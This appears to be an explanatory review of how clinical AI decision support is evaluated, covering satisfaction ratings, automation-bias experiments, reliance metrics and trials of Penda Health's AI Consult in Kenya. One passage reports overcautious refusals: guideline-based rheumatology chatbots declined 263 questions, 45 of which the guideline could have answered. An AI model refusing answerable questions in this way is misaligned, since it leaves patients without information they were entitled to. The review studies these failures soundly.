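In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed lay people medical answers that doctors had already assessed for accuracy, to test whether they could judge correctness. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had the early language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors judged 56% of GPT-3's answers to be of high accuracy and 44% of low accuracy. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the doctors marked only as "maybe" accurate, so not all of them were plainly wrong.

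In one experiment, 96 people rated answers from GPT-3 and from doctors without knowing who or what had written them. They called 95% of the accurate GPT-3 answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Average trust followed the same order, at 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 out of 5. They also said they would be about as likely to follow the inaccurate advice as the doctors' advice.

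These results slightly support the use of satisfaction ratings, because accurate answers scored higher than inaccurate ones. But the gap was small, and an evaluator who saw only the ratings of the inaccurate answers would conclude that GPT-3 matched a doctor. The comparison also favors GPT-3, because some of the HealthTap replies contain typing errors and broken sentences, which could explain why readers marked them down. The participants were imagining themselves as patients, and a person with a real illness might read more carefully.

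Experts are better judges, but knowing who wrote an answer may bias them. In the same study, doctors who didn't know the source of the answers found no significant difference between GPT-3 and the HealthTap doctors in accuracy, strength or completeness. Doctors who knew the source rated GPT-3 lower on all three. The two groups were different doctors, so knowing the source may not explain the whole gap. The result is still a good reason to hide the source from anyone who rates a chatbot's answers.

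### Why liking an answer and its being right come apart

Readers can see at once how an answer is written, but they usually need a textbook, a test result or time to find out whether it is correct. Researchers' questions often reflect this. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* (2026) asked patients whether they were satisfied with an answer, understood it, trusted it and found it reassuring, but not whether it was correct. Reassurance is the right response to most people who worry about the radiation from a chest X-ray, but a pregnant woman due to have an abdominal scan may need to be told to ask her doctor whether it can wait.

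In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* (2026), patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic who had asked language models about their own condition gave the replies a median score of 5 for comprehensibility and 4 for accuracy. They apparently suspected that a clear answer might not be entirely right, but they had no way to find out which part was wrong.

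This is worse because chatbots, like the SUS, usually collect ratings before the advice has had any consequences. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes ten chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases in Germany, each drawing its answers from the national guideline for one disease. Between September 2025 and January 2026 the chatbots gave 6,291 replies, each with "like" and "dislike" buttons. Users rated 42.5% of the replies and liked 92.9% of those.

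This is ordinary use by people with a real interest in the answers, which most studies of chatbots lack. But one user asked when a new medicine would start to work, and nobody can check that answer on the day. Most replies also received no rating. If all the users who gave no rating had been disappointed, the share of liked replies would be 39%. That is unlikely, but the ratings alone cannot rule it out.

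Patients also could not have noticed some of the faults, because a needless refusal looks the same to them as a proper one. In 263 cases a chatbot replied that it could not answer the question. Rheumatologists reviewed these cases and found that the guideline would have supplied an answer in 45. Wilhelmi and colleagues did not treat the likes as evidence of correctness. They used rheumatologists' ratings and a second language model to assess correctness, completeness and safety separately.

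### Automation bias

People may also trust an answer more because a machine produced it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error it causes in clinical work. Clinicians may follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it (an error of commission), or fail to act because the system did not prompt them to (an error of omission).

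*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on the standard scale of how suspicious it looks, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers made up the suggestions, so these figures measure how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how they work with a real product.

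Language models seem to have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

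Other doctors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so scores on the three cases with flawed advice probably fell by about twice as much. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the planted errors evidently did not discourage them from using it.

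Every doctor in that trial had access to AI advice, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were without help. People learn to follow the machine partly because doing so helps when it is right. The review also notes that users defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. Clinicians are therefore most likely to accept a mistake on the difficult questions where they most want help.

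Doctors' deference can change, however. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the set-up with 72 doctors and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy, based on the judgments of three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement came from information about when to doubt the advice and did not require the doctors to like the tool more or less.

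Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest that automation bias also explains the Soroka result, but this explanation fits only part of their data. In the second stage, the doctors did not know which answers came from a machine, so they could hardly have been deferring to one. Busy doctors who assumed the references were real and did not check them would have given the same ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the popular idea that fluent prose strengthens the bias as plausible but not directly tested.

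Doctors also do not always copy what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot used with real patients. The researchers tried to distinguish the notes of doctors assisted by PreA from those of doctors who worked without it, and did little better than chance. They took this as strong evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted PreA's text, but the result fits equally well with PreA having had no influence on the doctors' decisions. Experiments with planted errors probably overstate how often doctors go wrong in practice, because they make bad advice unusually common, but they still undermine the assumption that a clinician will catch the errors. AHRQ, the American healthcare quality agency, warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers of AI-generated content.

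### Does satisfaction at least predict use?

Satisfaction might also matter because people who like a tool may use it more. Developers of health apps have good reason to care about continued use, since users commonly lose interest within weeks.

For the trial in *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) started with a rule-based chatbot that read people's food diaries and reported on their calories and nutrients. They then added a language model to reword its repetitive messages. When 20 people compared the two kinds of message, they preferred the reworded version about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. The team also trained a second model to counsel people who were struggling with their diet.

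In the seven-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 81 people to one of three versions. Twenty-six had the original chatbot, 27 had the reworded messages, and 28 had the reworded messages and the counselling. Use fell in every group. The average number of messages each person sent per week fell from 23 to 10 in the first group and from 24 to 10 in the second. These two groups differed only in the wording of the messages, and no measure of use differed significantly between them. The third group used the chatbot on more days than the first, but its members also received an invitation every Friday to use the counselling.

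The language model did not improve diets or mood either. People using the full version moved 3.3 percentage points closer to their calorie goal, compared with 0.6 points for those using the original, but the difference in trend could have been due to chance. Of 18 comparisons between pairs of groups on calories and nutrients, one was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. A standard questionnaire on positive and negative emotions showed no significant differences.

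This is decent but limited evidence that wording people prefer does not increase use. The people who preferred the reworded messages were not in the trial. Participants received weekly vouchers and were told to use the chatbot at least five times a week, so payment may have hidden an effect that unpaid users would show. The language model was small, the chatbot often misunderstood what people typed, and 81 participants are too few to detect a modest benefit. Every group had some version of the chatbot, so the trial did not test whether such a chatbot is better than no chatbot.

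People also use tools they do not trust. At the ear, nose and throat clinic, 32% of patients surveyed had asked a language model about the condition that brought them there. Yet their median confidence was 2 in a model's recommendations and 5 in a doctor's. Models are free and available at any hour, which may matter more to people than trust.

Even where satisfaction increases use, greater use helps only if the advice improves more decisions than it worsens. Suppose 300 parents of feverish children use a chatbot. If it leads 6% of them to a better decision and 2% to a worse one, the net gain is 12 better decisions. A friendlier version that doubled the number of users would double the gain to 24. If the percentages were reversed, the friendlier version would double the net harm, and its satisfaction scores might be just as high.

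In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about tools for clinicians. They call it a "trap" to evaluate only trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, because these measures can be meaningful but often fail to capture when the AI is useful to a clinician.

Users' complaints can point to a clinical fault. At the end of the diet trial, one participant objected to a counselling message, pointing out that it risked encouraging an unhealthy habit. The message was meant to comfort and suggested that snacking could be seen as a way to fuel the body.

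## How can support for a clinical decision be measured?

A tool supports a clinical decision if the clinician decides better with it than without it. To measure this, an evaluator needs to know what the clinician would have decided alone, what the tool advised and what the clinician finally decided. A satisfaction questionnaire records none of these, and an expert's rating of the tool's answer covers only the advice.

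### The five rights

Designers of clinical decision support have long worked from a checklist called the "five rights". *Tasks for CDS implementation*, a US government guide, explains that support works best when the right information reaches the right person, in the right format, through the right channel and at the right point in the workflow. The checklist has no scores, but an evaluator can count something for each item.

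| Right | Question | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Is the advice correct for this patient? | Share of advice that independent clinicians judge correct, and share they judge harmful |
| Person | Does it reach someone who can act on it? | Share of advice that the person making the decision sees, with results for each type of user |
| Format | Can the clinician quickly see what to do and why? | Errors corrected and introduced when the same advice has different layouts |
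| Channel | Does it appear in a system the clinician already uses? | Share of visits in which the clinician opens or sees the advice |
| Time | Does it come before the decision, and not too often? | Share of advice that arrives before the decision, and alerts per 100 visits |

The way advice is delivered limits its effect, because advice that nobody opens cannot change a decision. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied the first version of AI Consult, the version with a button, at Penda Health's 16 clinics. Between July and September 2024, clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (46.8%). That is below the 60% that Korom and colleagues give, probably because use was still rising. One clinic used it in 29.3% of consultations in July, and another used it in 80.6% in September. The software was the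 same everywhere, so a low figure at one clinic reflects that clinic's staff and routines more than the model.

The usual measure of timing is alerts per 100 visits, which counts the messages that interrupt the clinician. Two tools might each correct two decisions per 100 visits, but one interrupts 10 times and the other 80 times. A clinician who has to read 40 messages to find one that matters will soon start dismissing them. *Right Idea, Wrong Time* describes an administrative alert that designers stopped from reappearing within four hours. It then fired 86% less often, and staff complied with it as often as before, so most of the earlier interruptions had apparently achieved nothing. The alert rate needs to be reported with a measure of benefit, because a tool that never interrupts anyone would get a perfect score.

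Timing also includes whether the advice comes before or after the clinician's own assessment. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own assessment first scored 82%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance.

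The evidence on output format is harder to interpret. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Those who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not significant. The list also seemed riskier, because radiologists gave its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases when that suggestion was wrong, compared with 25% to 31% when a single suggested diagnosis was wrong.

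But the three formats differed in accuracy as well as layout. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, in 75% when it gave a single answer, and in 65% when it produced a list and only the first item counted. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. This restriction also removed the cases in which the help mattered most, so the result is not conclusive, but it suggests that some of the apparent benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from more accurate answers.

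The five rights suit systems that put a message in front of the clinician. With a chatbot, the clinician decides when to ask, which model to use and what to tell it. Barish, Auerbach and Ranji (2026), in *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, therefore propose a different list for hospital doctors: right task, right model, right input, review and reconcile, and reflect on reasoning. They advise doctors to form their own diagnosis before asking, and to avoid language models in emergencies and for drug doses. They illustrate the list with one patient's story but do not test it. The advice to form a diagnosis first is still useful to evaluators, because a doctor who writes that diagnosis down gives them the baseline that most evaluations lack.

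### Counting the decisions that change

In an evaluation with such a baseline, the clinician records a decision, sees the advice, and then records a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used this sequence or a longer version of it.

Suppose clinicians decide 1,000 cases in this way, and a panel of specialists later establishes the right decision for each. In 100 cases the clinician is wrong at first and the advice is right, and the clinician switches to the advice in 60 of them. In 20 cases the clinician is right at first and the advice is wrong, and the clinician switches in 8. In the remaining 880 cases the clinician and the tool agree from the start, and both are right in 850 and wrong in 30.

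| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 60 | Error corrected |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 40 | Good advice rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Error introduced |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | Bad advice rejected |
| Right | Right | Right | 850 | Nothing to change |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Shared error |

The tool's advice is correct in 950 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians disagree with the tool in 120 cases and change their decision in 68 (57%) of them. They correct 60 errors and introduce 8, which raises their accuracy from 87% to 92.2%.

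The number of decisions changed is the easiest of these measures to collect and to misread, because it would still be 68 if every change had been for the worse. Similarly, the share of final decisions that match the advice can be high because the tool and the clinician would usually have agreed anyway.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so it takes two numbers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both, which use only the cases in which the clinician and the tool at first disagree and one of them is right:

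Relative AI reliance = errors corrected ÷ (errors corrected + good advice rejected) = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%

Relative self-reliance = bad advice rejected ÷ (bad advice rejected + errors introduced) = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

A clinician who accepts all of a tool's advice scores 100% on accepting correct advice and 0% on rejecting incorrect advice, while one who ignores the tool scores the reverse. Reporting only one of these measures can make either clinician look ideal.

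Accepting all of the tool's advice would produce more correct decisions. It would correct 100 errors and introduce 20, for a net gain of 80 instead of 52. This supports deferring to an accurate tool if all errors matter equally. But if an introduced error does *w* times as much harm as a corrected error prevents, the selective clinicians' net gain is 60 − 8*w*, and that of clinicians who always defer is 100 − 20*w*. The selective clinicians do better when *w* is above about 3.3. The ratio could easily exceed that for a tool that mostly corrects unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions but occasionally leads a doctor to dismiss a suspicion of meningitis.

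Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies took what they call the traditional view, which counts anyone who ends up following wrong advice as having relied on it too much. In the example, that is 38 of the 50 cases with wrong advice, or 76%. Another ten studies used the two relative measures above, by which clinicians gave in to wrong advice in 8 of 20 cases, or 40%. The difference comes from the 30 shared errors. The 76% figure includes these mistakes even though clinicians had already made them without the tool, while the 40% figure leaves out the harm a tool does by confirming a mistake, for instance when a doctor with doubts would otherwise have ordered another test. Shared errors are best reported separately.

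A usability score would include none of these counts, and trust ratings are little better. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, so a high rating doesn't measure whether they notice its mistakes.

Most of this research took place outside medicine. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used simulated AI systems. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what doctors would do, though the method of counting is easier to apply to medicine.

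### Net benefit

Weighting errors by their harm is also the idea behind net benefit, a measure that researchers use for models that estimate a patient's risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends it as part of a core set of measures, because accuracy alone cannot show whether a model is worth using. The formula is:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

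Here n is the number of patients. A true positive is a patient whom the model correctly selects for an action, such as an operation, and a false positive is one whom it selects unnecessarily. The threshold t is the lowest probability of disease at which the clinician would act. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary actions for each necessary one, so each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

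The guide applies this to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons decide whether a woman needs advanced surgery. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX selected 414 women with cancer and 164 without, out of 894. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9), or 0.44. By comparison, advanced surgery for nobody has a net benefit of 0, and advanced surgery for all 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, has a net benefit of 0.43. The advantage of ADNEX over advanced surgery for all is about 0.014, which its accuracy of 79% does not reveal and which is equivalent to sparing 13 of every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers.

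This calculation assumes that surgeons do what the model indicates. For decision support, an evaluator can avoid that assumption by applying the formula to the clinicians' final decisions. This also works for chatbots that give no probabilities. Suppose that 1,000 feverish children come to a clinic and 100 of them need hospital care. Without a tool, the clinicians refer 80 of the 100 and 150 other children. With it, they refer 90 of the 100 and 190 others. Accuracy falls from 83% to 80%, but net benefit at a threshold of 10% rises from 0.063 to 0.069, because ten more sick children reach hospital and the clinic considers 40 more unnecessary referrals acceptable in exchange.

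If the hospital is a day's journey away, the staff might accept at most two unnecessary referrals for each necessary one. The threshold is then one-third, each false positive counts for half a true positive, and net benefit falls from 0.005 to −0.005. Referring nobody would then be better than referring patients with the tool. Staff in each setting have to choose their own threshold, and they should do so before seeing the results. The formula also needs a yes-or-no action, so it suits a decision about referral better than a choice among five drugs.

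### Randomised studies with written cases

Most randomised studies of doctors and language models use vignettes, written descriptions of patients whose correct diagnosis the researchers already know. The best-known early one, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, found almost no effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that its 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little from a model that outperformed them. A second trial from the same period, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors questions about treatment and other next steps, many of which had no single right answer. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, reports that the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without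 it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case.

Newer trials with stronger models have mostly found larger gains, and some record enough data to identify where the rest of the potential benefit is lost. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, 86 of them board-certified doctors, named up to three diagnoses for each difficult kidney case. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of answers, compared with 37.2% for those without AI. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

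The group with AI answered each case before seeing the suggestion, so the corrections can be counted. In 178 answers the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the doctor corrected 85 of them. Relative AI reliance was therefore 48%, lower than in the invented example above. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. However, the 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 agreed. The trial does not report how often doctors who were right at first saw a wrong suggestion, so we cannot tell how well they resisted bad advice.

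Before seeing any suggestion, the group with AI was right in 25.4% of answers, compared with 37.2% for the group that never had AI. Doctors who knew help was coming may have tried less hard, or the groups may have differed by chance. Because the AI group started lower, its improvement from first to final answer (32 points) is much larger than the difference between the groups' final answers (20 points). The comparison group also had no other resources, so the AI probably looked more helpful than it would have beside a textbook or search engine.

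Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found a mismatch in the opposite direction. They randomly assigned 68 medical students in Marburg, Germany, to diagnose three cases either with their usual resources, mainly Google and medical reference sites, or with those resources plus ChatGPT-4o. Students with ChatGPT put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of answers, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for ChatGPT alone.

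ChatGPT's advice made the students less accurate in one of the three cases. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, but ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood disease. The share of students with the correct diagnosis fell from 73.5% before they consulted ChatGPT to 52.9% afterwards. The comparison group scored 55.9%, so the final scores alone differ by only three points and don't show the drop of more than twenty. A trial needs both a comparison group and recorded first answers, because either can mislead without the other.

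Roemer and colleagues report that students relied too much on ChatGPT in 8 of the 29 answers where it was wrong, and too little in 8 of the 73 where it was right. But in the arthritis case alone, 13 students ended up with ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis. The 8 cases of overreliance probably include only students whose first answer had been right, so the denominator is again a problem. Two students kept the correct diagnosis after asking ChatGPT about the age limit for the childhood disease. Roemer and colleagues recommend that users ask at least one challenging question whenever they are unsure.

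The students' opinions of ChatGPT did not reflect any of this. Afterwards, 91.2% called it easy to use and 97.1% said they would use it again for diagnosis. Their confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10, but the more confident students were more often right only when they worked without ChatGPT.

### What vignettes leave out

A vignette, like a test question in an output evaluation, contains only the facts its author chose, whereas a real patient may contradict the notes or have two diseases at once. In the Marburg trial, staff gave students a standard prompt and made them start again if they had not entered the whole case, but doctors at work don't get this supervision. The participants also had no queue of patients, could not order a test and wait for the result, and did not have to choose a treatment the patient could afford. They had to use the tool, whereas clinicians chose not to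 open it in more than half of the Kenyan consultations.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, included one of the missing parts, the conversation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, who answered only what the doctor asked. In about half, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer, and the doctors rated it highly. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

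The study's way of measuring reliance on wrong advice is worth copying. In the consultations without AI support, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctors could not see them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who did not see it did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them too. Most of the agreement with wrong advice was not caused by the advice, so an evaluator with only the first figure would have greatly overestimated the harm. The 17-point difference might be due to chance, since the study had few such cases.

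### Following advice in 1,469 real visits

In ordinary care, clinicians rarely write down a decision before they ask for advice. Researchers can instead compare the notes of clinicians with and without a tool, as in the PreA trial. At Penda, Agweyu and colleagues compared each final record with what the clinician had written before opening the tool.

One study used a random sample of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked AI Consult for its full set of comments, after excluding one follow-up visit. Kenyan doctors whom Penda had recruited and trained read the clinician's first notes, the model's reply and the final record. They attributed a change to the model only if it matched something specific in the reply and differed from the first notes.

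The advice looked very good by the usual standards. The reviewers judged that 1,455 replies (99%) agreed fully or mostly with local guidelines. Only 50 replies (3.4%) contained invented or inaccurate content. In one, the model misinterpreted "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

Yet 115 replies (7.8%) contained a recommendation that the reviewers considered potentially harmful, most often an inappropriate medicine. Only 14 replies failed to agree with guidelines, so at least 101 of these potentially harmful replies did agree. A reply can follow the guidelines on most points and still suggest the wrong drug. Evaluations should therefore count harmful recommendations separately from guideline agreement.

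Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 917 visits (62%), minor changes in 358 and major changes in 194. The reviewers had no safety concerns about the first notes in 922 of the 1,469 visits, so an unchanged note is not always a missed opportunity. But in 420 visits the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan, and in 362 of those the model had given helpful advice. The reviewers found that the tool had reduced an existing risk in 118 visits. The abstract describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118, but according to the detailed results it was fully removed in 67 and partly in 51. Those 67 visits are 12.1% of the 552 in which clinicians changed the record.

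Of 115 harmful recommendations, 67 reached the final record, 25 in full and 42 in part. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. If true, this would be alarming, because it would mean clinicians were more likely to reject good advice than bad.

The comparison is less reliable than it looks. The 22% seems to come from dividing 118 by all 547 visits in which the first notes raised a safety concern. Counting only the visits in which the model offered helpful advice (118 + 362) gives about 25%, which changes little. The 58% has a more serious problem. When the researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had marked as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. If that treatment then appears in the final record, the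 review counts it as harmful advice adopted, although the clinician did not switch. In the 1,000-case example, this would be a shared error. Clinicians may still be too ready to accept bad advice, but this study probably exaggerates how much more readily they accept it than good advice.

The reviewers' judgments also varied. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns, and a second reviewer checked only a random tenth of the records. The authors include Penda staff. Clinicians may have been about to make some of the changes that the reviewers credited to the tool anyway, because people often open a tool like this before they finish writing.

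Penda's own quality team followed up the visits with harmful advice and found no patient harmed by it. This is reassuring, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether the tool helped patients on balance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, included one and measured whether treatment failed within 14 days.

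## Does better decision support improve patient outcomes?

Researchers can learn whether a tool helps patients only by following them after they leave the clinic and comparing them with similar patients whose clinicians worked without the tool. Two studies have done this for the second version of AI Consult, which runs automatically in the medical records at Penda's clinics in Kenya and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

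### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups they describe total 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each stage of care from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

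The 16% reduction in diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and the 13% reduction in treatment errors (7% to 18%) were measured after a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool. Clinicians with the tool also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. The published figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

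Patients reported similar recovery with and without the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% were not feeling better when the tool had been used and 4.3% when it had not (p = 0.23). Korom and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because staff reached fewer than 40% of patients. Unplanned return visits to Penda were also about equally common, at 6.0% with the tool and 6.2% without it.

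All 36 clinicians who answered a survey said that AI Consult had improved the care they gave, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial. The other 21 clinicians with access did not answer.

OpenAI staff wrote the study with Penda staff, and OpenAI also paid for it and selected the physicians who rated the records. The raters did not know which group each record came from, which limits how far these interests could have affected the scores. However, AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI Consult group and 490 in the other. A physician who has only the notes cannot tell whether the clinician never asked a question or asked it and did not write it down. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in record-keeping. This is most likely for history-taking, which had the largest fall in errors.

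Two physicians scoring the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement like this usually makes a real difference between groups harder to detect, rather than creating a false one, so it is not a reason to dismiss the result.

### The randomised trial

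*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a larger test of patient outcomes, which began four days after that study ended. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025 they treated the trial's 9,691 patients, who did not know which group their clinician was in. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits but took no part in the trial's design or analysis.

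The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in. Follow-up was much better than in the earlier study, and the researchers lost contact with only 90 patients.

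Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure, because the interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds.

The table gives the main results. A ratio below 1 favours the tool in the first two rows, and a ratio above 1 favours it in the others.

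| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55–1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30–1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28–2.36 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24–2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25–2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48–1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67–1.08 |
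| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70–1.49 |

An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and gave the ratings in the third, fourth and fifth rows. These ratings confirm the earlier study's finding that documented care is better when clinicians have the tool. But when the researchers also checked particular decisions, clinicians with AI Consult were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly or to diagnose high blood pressure. These comparisons involved fewer patients, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

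Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups. The 826 patients who answered the questions never saw AI Consult, and the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it. A clinic that judged the tool by patient satisfaction would have concluded that it had no effect, although the clinicians' survey from the earlier study suggested that it improved care in every case.

The model cost an average of $0.04 per patient. In an analysis the researchers added after the trial, antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, which more than covers the model's cost. This comparison excludes a clinic's software, training and supervision costs.

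### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. Both can be true because the two groups drew very different shares of their patients from each clinic. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, so most of a clinic's patients could end up in one group. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

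If patients at one clinic are sicker and most of them happen to see clinicians with the tool, the tool's group can have more failures even if the tool helps. The example below uses real patient numbers for Zimmerman and for two other clinics, Pipeline and Umoja 1, combined, but the numbers of failures are invented.

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) | 16 of 401 (4.0%) |
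| Pipeline and Umoja 1 | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 20 of 1,308 (1.5%) |
| Total | 37 of 1,488 (2.5%) | 36 of 1,709 (2.1%) |

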